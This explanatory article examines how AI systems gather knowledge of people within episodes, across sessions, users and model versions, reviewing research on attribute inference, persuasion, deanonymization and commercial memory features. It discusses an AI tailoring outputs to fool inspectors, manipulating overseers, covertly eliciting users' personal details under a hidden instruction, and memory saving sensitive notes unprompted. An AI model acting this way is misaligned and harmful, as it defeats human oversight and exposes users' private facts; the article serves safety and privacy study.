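# How AI systems accumulate knowledge of people within an episode, across sessions, across users and across model versions

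## By what routes can an AI system come to know people, and why would anyone limit them?

An AI system gets information about people from what its users type and may also draw on notes from earlier conversations. A great deal comes from the human-written text its developers trained it on before anyone used it. How this information accumulates matters to AI safety researchers, who worry that a system with a good understanding of people could manipulate them, and to privacy researchers, who worry about who holds facts about whom. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that take in text and compute what is likely to come next. Saying that such a system "knows" something about people means only that it carries information about them that can change its output, and doesn't imply belief or consciousness.

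### Where the information sits

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three places where a deployed system holds information.

The first route is the **weights**, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Developers set them by training on a very large body of text, adjust them with sample answers and human ratings, and then freeze them. Lin calls the result a lossy, biased compression of the training data. Ordinary use, such as a conversation, does not change the weights.

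The **context** is the text and other input available to the model while it works, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has attached. Developers measure its maximum size, the context window, in tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a window of 128,000 tokens.

An AI system may have a **memory store** outside the model that holds notes, summaries or past conversations. The software around the model adds items from the store to the context when they seem relevant. The model can't use an item until it is in the context.

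An **episode** is one self-contained run of a system, from the first input to the last output, after which the operator can wipe the system's working state. A **session** is a single sitting by one user. If a user asks three unrelated questions in one sitting and clears the conversation after each, that is one session and three episodes.

The word "stateless" is more confusing because people use it in different senses. Lin means only that the weights stay fixed during use, which is equally true of a chatbot that stores extensive notes about its user. Programmers use the word for an interface that doesn't carry the conversation over from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for people who build software on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the programmer's software must send the full conversation history with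 each request. OpenAI's guide for developers likewise calls each request "independent and stateless". A chat on such an interface is continuous because the model rereads it each time. With the user's twentieth message, the model receives the previous nineteen again, along with its own replies, and all of this still counts as one episode.

For knowledge of people, a stricter sense of "stateless" matters. A **stateless system** starts every episode with the same weights, an empty context and no memory store. Whether a product is stateless in this sense depends on how its developers build it. The same OpenAI guide that describes stateless requests also describes a "conversation object" that a programmer can reuse across sessions and devices, and a system built on that is not stateless.

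### A solver and its 200 engineers

Suppose a firm gives its 200 engineers a **solver**, an AI system that handles only technical problems and whose designers want it to know little about people. An engineer pastes in a problem, such as a bracket that keeps cracking under vibration, exchanges a few messages with the solver and takes the answer away. The next problem, from the same engineer or another, starts a new episode with an empty context. The solver has no memory store, and its weights don't change until the developer releases the next version.

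*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) already argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each performing bounded tasks, instead of a single agent with goals of its own. Drexler wanted strong models of human approval and disapproval to inform these services. The solver is also confined to a bounded task, but it lacks this knowledge of people.

Knowledge of people can enter such a system, or build up in it, by four routes:

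1. **Per-episode.** The model learns from what it has in front of it. The engineer's message describes a bracket, but it also has a tone, a vocabulary and a deadline in it, and a model can infer things from these that the engineer never stated.
2. **Cross-session.** Something survives from one of a user's sessions to the next, usually in a memory store, and a picture of that user accumulates.
3. **Cross-user.** The developer pools data from many users and changes the system in light of it, so that the habits of 200 engineers affect the answers a newcomer gets.
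4. **Cross-generation.** Knowledge passes from one model version into later ones, for instance when the developer trains the new model on conversations with the old.

The last two routes, cross-user and cross-generation, often occur together because pooled data commonly reach the weights through a new version. The cross-user route raises the question of whose data the developer combined, while the cross-generation route raises the question of what survives when a new model replaces the old one. Both use **deployment data**, meaning everything that a system's use produces: conversations, ratings, users' edits to the answers, and records of who used what and when.

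Three controls can limit what an AI system learns about people. A **reset** wipes working state between episodes. Knowing that someone has reset a system is of little use without knowing what they wiped, which might be the context, the memory store or even the weights. A **memory limit** caps how much information may pass from one episode to the next. The natural unit for the cap is the **bit**, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A **retraining ban** forbids the developer to change the weights by training on data from use. Such bans differ a good deal in whose data they cover, which kinds of data they cover, and which models they apply to.

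### Whose knowledge, and knowledge of what

Knowing a particular person is different from knowing people in general. *Particular* knowledge is facts about one identifiable individual, such as that the engineer with the cracking bracket is new to the job and never checks unit conversions. *General* knowledge is regularities in how people think, write and react, such as that reviewers approve a design more readily when it comes with a neat table of safety factors. Particular knowledge can lead to general knowledge, as when a developer sees 150 engineers skip the same check and learns something about engineers.

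Most public worry is about AI systems' knowledge of particular people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favors personalization but warns that personalized systems "gain powerful capabilities for manipulation", because a system that models one user's values, biases and emotional weak points could pick the argument that works on that user.

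The best available measurements suggest that knowing particular facts about a person does little to help an AI system persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. In some conditions, the model was given the person's starting opinion, their explanation of it and sometimes nine facts such as age, gender and party. This information added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, and no more than one point under any method tested. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 pooled conversations to predict which reply would move a listener most. The persuading model then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score, which added 2.32 points in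 two open models.

General knowledge had a larger effect than personal facts, but the gap was small in the leading commercial models, where the pooled-data method added only about 0.63 points. The conversations were also between strangers and lasted nine minutes on average, so the experiment did not test an assistant that has worked with someone for a year and holds far more than nine demographic facts. It does show that a system can become more persuasive without learning anything about the individual it is talking to, which is a problem for any safeguard that protects only individual facts.

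A model and the company that runs it hold information separately, and either can have information the other lacks. OpenAI saves responses from its developer interface for 30 days by default, but the model that wrote them starts the next request without them. The company also promises not to train on such data without the customer's explicit consent. Anthropic has a research tool for studying stored conversations, Anthropic Insights, and after a trial run on a public dataset it has let outside partners use the tool to study their own research questions. What the partners learn about Claude's users this way doesn't change Claude's weights. Lin advises people who write rules for AI to ask, for each layer, where the data are stored, who can access them, and what the policy is on keeping them and reusing them for training.

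A dispute from September 2026 illustrates this distinction. Anthropic had claimed that its AI made a biological discovery. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an expert at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. If the team's research did contribute to the finding, it could have done so through the model's weights, if Anthropic trained on the conversations, or through Anthropic's staff, if they read them. Showing that Anthropic had not trained on the conversations would not rule out that its staff had read them.

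### The safety case for ignorance

*Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by the researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, urged caution about systems that model humans. Its subject was artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work. The term "human models" refers mainly to models of how people judge things, such as a program that accurately predicts whether a person will approve of an outcome. The trouble comes from the gap between these judgments and what people would want on full reflection.

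Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a system that designs a city's transit network. Its developers run it on made-up city data, and the results look good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the developers should trust it with the real city depends on whether it models humans. If it does not, the design probably looks good because it is good. A system that does model humans may have tailored the design to look good to the people inspecting it.

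Suppose half the designs from either system are sound, and inspectors approve 90 percent of the sound ones. If the system has no model of the inspectors, they also approve 10 percent of its bad designs, so an approved design is sound with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent. If the system does have a model of them, 60 percent of its bad designs get through, and the probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 percent. The inspectors have done nothing differently, but their test has lost its independence. In the essay's terms, there is now more *mutual information* between the system's output and the human audit, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other by more bits.

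Avoiding human models does not remove the problem entirely, as the essay concedes. When designers reject a flawed output, they fix the system and test it again, and over many rounds this favors versions whose flaws they fail to notice. The essay describes this pressure as weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges directly. Still, it allows knowledge of people to build up from one version to the next without any single model studying anyone.

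The other main argument concerns mistakes in construction. Any first attempt at a powerful system may differ slightly from the intended design, so it would be safer if similar designs were harmless too. The essay's most quoted claim is that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A good psychological model of its overseers makes it much easier for a system to hide an activity from them or persuade them to accept it, and a small error in the system's aims could be enough to make it use the model that way. A system that knows little beyond materials and vibration would have to change more before it could manipulate people. The essay also gives some more speculative reasons, including that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

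Since 2019, AI systems have gained the capability that this argument leads to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen their topics and prepared for about eight paid hours. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Open persuasion differs from manipulation but draws on much of the same knowledge.

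In a later conversation, which Bensinger posted as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021), Garrabrant put less emphasis on the risk that a system would slide from modeling people into manipulating them, and more on whether an overseer could tell the two apart. Someone who looks inside a system might learn to distinguish thought about physics from thought about people, but it seemed to him nearly hopeless to distinguish benign thought about people from manipulative thought. On this view, keeping a solver ignorant of people is valuable because its overseers can easily check whether it is thinking about people at all.

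### Shah's replies

The other party to that conversation was Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. He had already responded to the essay in 2019, and he objected less to its reasoning than to the strategy. He argued that a useful system must pick the behavior people want from an enormous space of possible behaviors, and that each bit of information halves the space. Picking one behavior out of 1,024 takes ten bits, and realistic tasks take vastly more. Nearly all of those bits are information about what humans want, so a system with enough of them to be very useful understands humans well, even if nobody set out to teach it. With less of that information, the system performs worse. Developers could accept worse performance only if they had little to fear from competitors, which Shah thought unlikely.

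Shah's other reply concerns oversight. Developers can train a system on results alone, such as whether a bracket held, or they can also have people judge its reasoning. Judging the reasoning may catch bad habits before they do damage, but it also teaches the system what its judges look for. Garrabrant raised this point in 2021 as an argument against such methods. Shah accepted it but drew the opposite conclusion, because a rule against human models would also rule out human oversight of how a system thinks, and that oversight could be worth more than keeping the system ignorant of people. He guessed that such oversight would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a figure he admitted to making up, but would add perhaps one percent in a system built for sales or marketing, where the task already involves a lot of information about people.

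The first reply has less force for the 200 engineers than it does in general. The problem of a cracking bracket involves loads, materials and a budget, and an engineer can write most of that down without describing anyone. Shah himself favored steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales. Even so, Kumar and Garrabrant admit that no task is entirely free of information about people, since a puzzle carries traces of whoever set it. They also suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to form models of humans than one trained on human text and video. A solver built on a language model was trained on human text, so it starts with a lot of general knowledge about people, and limits on its use can govern only what gets added to that knowledge.

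The reply about oversight is harder to dismiss, because a firm that cares about safety will want its engineers to check the solver's reasoning and report what they find. Shah also raised a difficulty about systems far more capable than any human. If such a system had goals, it would have reason to learn about the people around it, and it might do so quickly even if it knew little at the start. Initial ignorance protects people only while it lasts, so the protection depends largely on which routes stay open once the system is in use.

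### Privacy, a separate reason

People have a claim to control who holds facts about them, and this is a reason for limits even for someone who rejects everything Kumar and Garrabrant wrote. If the firm's logs leak and reveal that one engineer asked the solver how to hide an error from a supervisor, the leak harms the engineer even if no model ever learns of it. Lin places many of the privacy risks in the logs and profiles stored outside the model, which belong to the company.

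The two reasons therefore support different limits. If the developer removes every name and identifying detail from the engineers' conversations and trains the next solver on the rest, this improves the engineers' privacy, but the new solver may still have learned what makes an engineer sign off on a design. If the developer instead keeps full, named transcripts for ten years and never trains on them, the model learns nothing from them, but each added transcript increases the risk to the engineers' privacy.

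## What can a system work out about a person in a single episode?

Even if nobody stores anything, a model can infer facts that a person never stated within a single episode by combining the message in its context with the general knowledge of people in its weights. Researchers call this **attribute inference**, where an attribute is a fact about someone, such as their age, occupation or home city.

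### From a cue to a fact

Training makes a language model better at predicting what comes next in human writing, which depends partly on who is writing. For instance, drivers in Melbourne often have to make a "hook turn", a right turn from the left-hand lane. Someone who has just complained about one is more likely to go on to mention Melbourne than Madrid, so learning this link improves the model's predictions. Developers don't have to teach the link deliberately. The model learns to link slang with age, jargon with trade, and certain mistakes with inexperience in the same way.

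When the model is in use, the context determines which of these links it applies. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post that mentions traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, the price of karak (a spiced milk tea) and a mall that was crowded before the sunset prayer. Many Gulf cities have malls and roundabouts, but Industrial Area is a well-known district of Doha. The post's writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games, which suggests an age of about 28 to 33. None of these details is private, and the writer doesn't state a city or an age.

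The solver's users leave cues of this kind too. Suppose one of the 200 engineers writes: "The bracket has to survive 5 lakh cycles and it cracks at 2. The stress is only half the yield strength, so why does it fail? I need a fix before the Diwali shutdown." *Lakh* is a South Asian word for 100,000, which suggests where the engineer works. Diwali falls in October or November, so the engineer needs the fix by then. The question suggests inexperience, because most engineers who work on vibration know that metal under repeated loading can crack at stresses far below its yield strength (the stress at which it bends permanently).

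Some invented numbers show how the cues in the three-sentence message about a bracket combine. Suppose 40 of the 200 engineers work in the firm's Indian office, and only they would write "lakh". Ten of the 40 are new. A new engineer with this problem has a 40 percent chance of asking about yield strength, and an experienced one has a 4 percent chance. The expected number of askers is then 10 × 0.40 = 4 among the new engineers and 30 × 0.04 = 1.2 among the experienced ones, so the probability that the writer is one of the ten new engineers is 4 / 5.2, or 77 percent.

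Training pushes a language model's predictions in the same direction as this sum, although the model does not do the sum explicitly. Its weights hold rough equivalents of the 40 and 4 percent, learned from textbooks and from forums where beginners ask questions. It would have the firm's headcounts only if someone put them in its context. Without them it could still infer that the writer is probably a junior engineer in South Asia, but it could be wrong, since an engineer from Pune may well write "lakh" while working in Munich.

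### Measurements on public posts

Researchers had trained programs to guess an author's age or gender long before chatbots, usually with a separate program and labeled data for each attribute. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) did the first systematic study of how well general-purpose language models infer such attributes without special training. They took 520 public Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments, and spent about 112 hours labeling the profiles by hand for eight attributes. They gave nine models only the comments.

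GPT-4, the best of the nine models, matched the human label on its first guess 85.5 percent of the time and within three guesses 95.2 percent of the time. It did best on sex (97.8 percent) and place of birth (92.7), and worst on education (67.8) and income (62.5). It got 86.2 percent of locations right even though it had to name the place instead of choosing from a list. The human labelers, unlike the models, could use a search engine and see which forum each comment came from. The models cost about a hundredth as much as the labelers and took about 1/240 of the time. Larger models did better. Meta's Llama 2 reached 51 percent with 7 billion weights and 66 percent with 70 billion.

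The 85.5 percent measures how well a model reads a cue when there is one. Staab and colleagues did not have the true answers about these people, so they scored the models against a careful human reader's conclusions from the same posts. They kept only the 1,066 labels the reader was at least fairly sure of, or about two of the eight attributes per person. They had also picked forums where people were likely to reveal such things. The chance of learning a given fact about a random person from a random text is therefore much lower.

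Accuracy can also mislead when one group makes up most of the sample. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports that Claude guessed people's race from their real posts with 79 percent accuracy, but 79 percent of the panel was White, so guessing "White" every time without reading the posts would have scored the same. Claude correctly identified 96 percent of the White writers and did about as well as chance on everyone else.

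Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *InferPriv*. Five recent models answered routine requests, such as a hotel's questions about a booking, on behalf of fictional users. In some runs the user's file contained three records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as a health condition, and in control runs it did not. A separate model read only the request and the reply and guessed the sensitive fact. The researchers subtracted the rate at which it named that fact in the control runs from the rate in the runs with the records.

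When Huang and colleagues told the models to protect the user's privacy, three of the five almost never named the sensitive fact. The reader's top three guesses still included it in 16 to 25 percent of cases, after the subtraction. A request for blackout curtains and a room away from the elevators suggested insomnia, and a request for low-sodium food suggested high blood pressure. The rates for a single message would be somewhat lower, because the researchers sampled five replies per case and counted the case if any of them was revealing. The experiment still shows that a writer who takes care not to state a fact can reveal it in a short message about a hotel room.

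### What one conversation reveals

A conversation can give a model more information about a person than a hotel booking does, especially on a subject like mental health, which invites people to talk about themselves. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) drew 240 profiles from a US national health survey and had Claude play each person in a chat about a difficult period in their life. They instructed Claude to treat personal information as private and not to volunteer it. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile, then read each finished chat and made up to three ranked guesses for each of 21 attributes.

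The model found enough evidence in an average chat to guess at nine attributes, and its first guess was right 76.5 percent of the time. It correctly identified 33 percent of the 21 attributes in the whole profile on its first guess, or 41 percent if any of its three guesses counts. In the most revealing chat, the model correctly worked out that the user was a 43-year-old woman with a master's degree who treated patients in a hospital, lived with her husband and child, and had diagnoses of anxiety and depression.

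The results depended heavily on the attribute. Facts about mental health came up in most chats, but users often expressed them vaguely, and the model's first guess was right 74.6 percent of the time. Demographic facts came up less often, but the first guess was right 80.4 percent of the time. The table compares the synthetic chats with real counseling transcripts. Nobody has the true profiles for the real transcripts, so for those we know only how often the model made a guess.

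| Attribute | Synthetic chats in which the model made a guess | First guess correct | Real counseling sessions in which the model made a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 97.5% | 94.9% | 57.5% |
| Severity of depression | 85.8% | 72.8% | 27.4% |
| Age | 47.1% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| Occupation | 45.0% | 64.8% | 25.9% |
| Education | 27.9% | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Sex | 25.4% | 100% | 85.8% |

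The two sets averaged almost the same number of attributes per conversation, 9.03 and 9.11, but the mix of attributes differed. Claude, playing a distressed person, talked about symptoms. Real clients mention a husband, a college course or a grandchild in passing, which reveals their sex, education and age. So the study probably overstates how much such chats reveal about mental health and understates how much they reveal about everything else.

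The length of a chat mattered little. Users sent between 6 and 34 messages, and differences in length accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in how many attributes the model could guess at, or about 6 percent in the real transcripts. Capping the number of messages per episode would probably do little for users' privacy, though Wang and colleagues compared different conversations and did not cut the same conversation short at different points. The user's level of distress made no measurable difference.

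Their most alarming figure is that 45 percent of the chats exposed all six of the most sensitive attributes. That figure allows three guesses per attribute, and one of the six is a distress score with only three levels, so three guesses cover every possible answer. The first-guess figure of 33 percent is the better guide, but it is still somewhat generous because none of the scores is adjusted for what a guesser could get right from knowing only that someone had come to talk about their mental health.

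The results are very different for real conversations on ordinary subjects. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, June 2026) used a public set of 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries who had described themselves in a questionnaire. It tested whether Kimi K2.6, a strong Chinese model, could identify seven attributes of a user, such as age group and gender, from a single conversation, and compared it with a program that always names the most common group. Kimi did better than the program on gender (58.6 out of 100 against 49.8) and proficiency in English (70.4 against 58.9). It scored slightly lower on age, marital status, ethnicity and religion, and much lower on education (33.0 against 59.7). Kimi named the most common groups too often, though it would have scored higher on the other five attributes if it had always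 named them.

Kimi, a 2026 model, did worse at this than GPT-4 seemed to do in 2023. Part of the reason may be that the researchers had switched off Kimi's step-by-step reasoning to save computing costs, but most of it is probably that the models had to answer different questions. Staab and colleagues scored GPT-4 only where a human reader had found evidence, and in the mental health study the model could decline to guess. Kimi had to name a group for every attribute, even though most conversations contain no evidence about most attributes. The results are consistent if models read cues well but ordinary text contains few of them.

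The solver's episodes are likely to be uneven in the same way. A statement of a vibration problem will rarely reveal the writer's religion or marital status, but it will often reveal a good deal about their skill, haste and confidence. Those traits matter more to a system trying to get its answer accepted, and none of these studies measured them.

A chatbot can also ask for information it lacks. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a hidden instruction to find out a user's home, age and sex during a pleasant chat. GPT-4 also played the users, 20 invented people who were told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 chats, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2 percent of the time. The solver has innocent reasons to ask where a part will be used and by when, and the answers narrow down the possibilities just as well.

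### From a profile to a name

A system that knows only general facts about someone, such as that they are a junior engineer in India, can sometimes use a search engine to find out who they are. Anthropic removed some identifying details from interviews in which an AI asked 125 scientists how they use AI in their research, then published the transcripts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) chose 33 of the scientists who had talked about their past research. They turned each transcript into a short profile and asked an agent, a model that can run a series of web searches on its own, to find the person.

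The agent gave a name in 11 of 33 cases and refused or gave no name in the other 22. The researchers checked the 11 matches by hand, judged nine to be right and rejected two that the transcripts contradicted. They acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the nine, since the scientists spoke on the understanding that they would stay anonymous, so there is no answer key. The rate of nine in 33 also comes from people describing their own projects, which scientists publish under their own names.

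The agent could identify these scientists without having learned about them in training. It needed only enough general knowledge to recognize which details in an interview would be distinctive, and it found the rest on the web. A solver without web access could recognize only people described in its training data. One that can search for technical papers could find an engineer's patent or conference talk from the description of an unusual bracket, possibly while only looking for a way to fix the bracket.

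### Does a model form a picture of the user unasked?

In all these experiments someone told a model to guess, but nobody tells the solver to guess anything about its users. If it does so anyway, the picture it forms of a user could affect every answer. Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to keep such a picture out of a system like this.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a representation of the user inside a Llama 2 chat model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A **probe** is a simple program that researchers train to predict something from these activations. If the probe succeeds, researchers usually conclude that the model represents that thing internally. Chen and colleagues had two language models write thousands of conversations in which the user was,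 for example, an adolescent or a person of high social status. They then added the opening words of a sentence about the user, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the activations at that point. On conversations not used in training, the probes correctly identified the user's age 98 percent of the time, gender 94 percent, education 96 percent and socioeconomic status 97 percent.

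In October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how much of this success requires the model at all. Garg trained an ordinary text classifier, which only counts words and short strings of letters, on the same conversations. It reached 92 to 98 percent, and 91 to 98 percent from the user's messages alone. Garg calls such a score the *floor*, because a probe has to exceed it to show that the model adds something to the wording. The best score that anyone could get from the full input is the *ceiling*, and a probe's result can then be expressed as

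share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For gender, the probe scores 0.94, the floor is 0.92 and the ceiling is 1, so the fraction is 0.02 / 0.08, or a quarter. The eight-point gap between floor and ceiling is too narrow for the fraction to mean much, and for education the fraction is negative. Garg relies instead on comparing the probes' scores directly with the floor, and all four scores lie within the margin of error of the floor.

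The result doesn't show that the model lacks a picture of its users. The models that wrote the conversations were instructed to make the attribute visible, so the probes could detect it from the wording whether or not the model had formed a picture of the user. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by one of the two models and tested it on conversations by the other, the score fell to between 76 and 90 percent, which suggests that part of the signal came from the first model's writing habits and not from the user.

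This argument doesn't undermine another piece of evidence from Chen and colleagues. They shifted the model's activations in the direction that a probe associated with one kind of user, then compared the answers. GPT-4 correctly identified the direction of the shift from the answers to 93 to 100 percent of the 30 test questions for each attribute. Before the shift, the model's answer to a question about travel to Hawaii offered both direct and connecting flights. After a shift toward low socioeconomic status, its answer was that no direct flights existed. The model clearly has internal settings that make it answer as if to a poorer user, but the experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary conversation ever moves those settings far enough to matter.

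A better test needs conversations in which the topic and the user's stated identity vary separately. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 such conversations from templates for *Reading Between the Prompts*. They trained their probes only on introductions, in which the user either stated a group ("I am a 16-year-old") or stated nothing. They then applied the probes to conversations in which users who had stated nothing talked about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of them stereotypical of a group. A probe could not succeed by matching words, because terms like "miso soup" never appear in the introductions.

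The topics had a strong effect on some models. In Google's Gemma 2, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics and 7.4 percent of those with neutral ones. In Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero. Even when users had stated their gender, topics stereotypical of another gender led the Llama probe to the wrong one up to 38.6 percent of the time. When the researchers asked the models directly for the user's race or gender, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of answers. The stereotypes appeared more when the question was indirect. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian things, for example, Llama wrote a story about a festival "from my culture" with Korean street food and K-pop.

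This is the best evidence so far that a model can form an impression of its user without being asked to. However, a probe that reacts to miso soup may be detecting only that the conversation is about Asian food. The researchers also inserted the opening of a sentence about the user before they read the activations, as Chen and colleagues had done, and this may have prompted an impression that the model had not already formed.

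In real conversations, models show only faint signs of having formed an impression of the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two small models using conversations by real people. The probes slightly outperformed simple baselines in some of the models' later layers. The researchers also tested whether a user's background affected the models' advice by adding questions to the end of each conversation, such as what starting salary to ask for. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the average gap between the two groups furthest apart was $342. Recommendations differed by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

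The topic a user discussed affected Gemma's recommendations more than the user's group did. Recommendations to two users from the same group differed by $1,483 on average if the users had discussed the same topic and by $1,677 if they had not. For two users from different groups, the averages were $1,508 and $1,681. A change of topic therefore added roughly $170 to $190 to the difference, and a change of group added between $4 and $25.

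However, the topic of a conversation can act as a stand-in for the user's group. Younger users talk about looking for a job more often than older users do, and the models recommended lower salaries after such conversations. Younger users therefore got slightly lower recommendations on average, which could happen without any model working out their age.

If the firm's Indian office designs brackets and its German office designs turbines, the solver could produce the same difference in treatment between the offices based on the parts alone, with no picture of any engineer. Someone who inspected it for a picture of the user would find nothing wrong. Garrabrant's hope that overseers could easily check whether a system is thinking about people looks harder to fulfill if thinking about brackets can have some of the same effects.

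### Why a reset comes too late

Wiping the context after an episode's last output can't prevent the model from making inferences about a person during the episode. By then, whatever the model inferred has already had its effect on the answer. The reset does keep the inference from lasting, which matters a good deal for what can build up over time. But the next episode starts from the same weights, so if the engineer writes "lakh" again tomorrow, the solver can make the same inference.

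The inference needs both a cue in the context and knowledge in the weights, so a control has to reduce one or the other. Cues are hard to remove. When Staab and colleagues used a commercial anonymizing tool to remove places, names, dates, ages, organizations and amounts of money from their dataset of Reddit comments, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86 to 55 percent. The tool cut accuracy from 85.0 to 43.9 percent on attributes that a human labeler had found very easy to spot, but only from 69.2 to 61.5 percent on those the labeler had found very hard, because the evidence for them lay in phrasing and context that the tool didn't detect as personal.

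The firm could go further and replace the message box with a form that has fields for material, dimensions, load and number of cycles. That would remove the "lakh", the Diwali shutdown and the tone, but not the mistake about yield strength if the engineer's own calculation is part of the problem. The solver has to see that mistake to correct it.

Reducing the knowledge in the weights means training on less human writing, or on none, as Kumar and Garrabrant suggested with their computer-generated worlds. The solver would then be unable to interpret an engineer's cues and would lose much of its ability to understand the engineer's English. Training a model to refuse questions about people's attributes is easier, but it only limits explicit statements about those attributes. In the template experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues, the models almost never named the stereotyped group when asked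 directly, even though the same conversations had already changed their activations and some of their other answers.

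## What builds up about one person when a system keeps memory across sessions?

A chatbot with a memory store keeps some of what it has inferred about a user after an episode ends, so its picture of that user can grow for months.

### How a note gets written and comes back

Suppose the firm replaces its solver with a chatbot that has a memory, and an engineer writes, "I'm new to fatigue analysis, so please show every step." In the older version of ChatGPT's memory, the model can answer and call a small program named *bio*, which stores a sentence such as "User is new to fatigue analysis and wants every step shown." The engineer can ask for this by writing "remember that", but the model may also save a detail unprompted if it seems useful for later conversations.

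When the engineer opens a new chat the next day, the software puts the stored notes into the context ahead of the first message. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the simplest version of this step as

p = [M ‖ q],

where M is the full set of notes, q is the new question, the bars mean that one text follows the other, and p is what the model receives. The notes can affect the answer just as they would if the engineer had typed them that morning.

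A list of notes gets long and goes out of date, so the companies have moved toward summaries and revisions. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's newer memory continually updates a broad summary of the user and can look up old chats when they seem relevant. Claude saves separate topics while the user is chatting, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An older version, which a few organizations still have, writes a single summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. Gemini generates "personalized insights" from past chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in mid-2026.

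### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep in late 2026

The three products differ most in how they treat sensitive subjects and in what a user must do to remove a fact.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of remembered information | Past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions and, on some plans, files and connected apps such as Gmail | Chats and some tasks that Claude carries out for the user | Past chats, details the user asked it to save and, for eligible users, connected Google apps |
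| Health, religion and similar subjects | Can enter memory if the user mentions them | Stay out of memory unless the user opts in | Can shape answers if the user has mentioned them |
| What the user can inspect | A summary that may omit details, and sources listed under some answers | A list of topics, each open to editing | Past chats and the details saved on request |
| How to remove a fact | Delete the note, the original chat and any other copy | Delete or edit the topic | Delete every chat that contains it and disconnect any app that holds it |

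Claude's memory is on by default for individual users. So is Gemini's, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Claude refuses to save a few kinds of information, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks.

A system may keep what it has stored about a person after memory is switched off. If a ChatGPT user turns memory off, the old chats remain, and ChatGPT can build new memories from them if the user turns it back on. Claude users can *pause* memory, which keeps the existing memory but stops Claude from using it, or *reset* it, which permanently deletes it. The owner of a Claude business account can also switch memory off for everyone on the account. The existing entries stay in storage, but users can't see or delete them until the owner switches memory back on.

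OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also offer chats that stay out of the user's history, but each company keeps a copy for a while. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default, and longer for some business customers, according to *Use incognito chats*. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours. The companies don't train models on any of these chats. However, if a ChatGPT user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one, and OpenAI may train on it if the user's settings allow.

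None of these temporary or incognito chat modes is strictly stateless. ChatGPT users can choose whether a temporary chat draws on existing memories, but even if they choose not to, OpenAI reserves the right to use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. Claude's incognito chats don't use the memory store, but they can still use preferences the user has written in their profile. Gemini's temporary chats use up to 24 hours of the user's chat as context.

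### What the stores contain

Two studies have examined notes that ChatGPT wrote about real users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses ChatGPT records donated by 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained them through their rights under European data protection law. The records of 65 donors contained notes, 2,050 in all. The researchers searched the message before each note for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". They found a request in only 84 cases and concluded that ChatGPT had written the other 96 percent unprompted.

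GPT-4o classified 28 percent of the notes as containing personal data as the law defines it. It classified 7 percent as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health or religion, and 54 percent of the people with notes had at least one note with such protected data. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not proactively save sensitive information. The percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own only 74 percent of the time.

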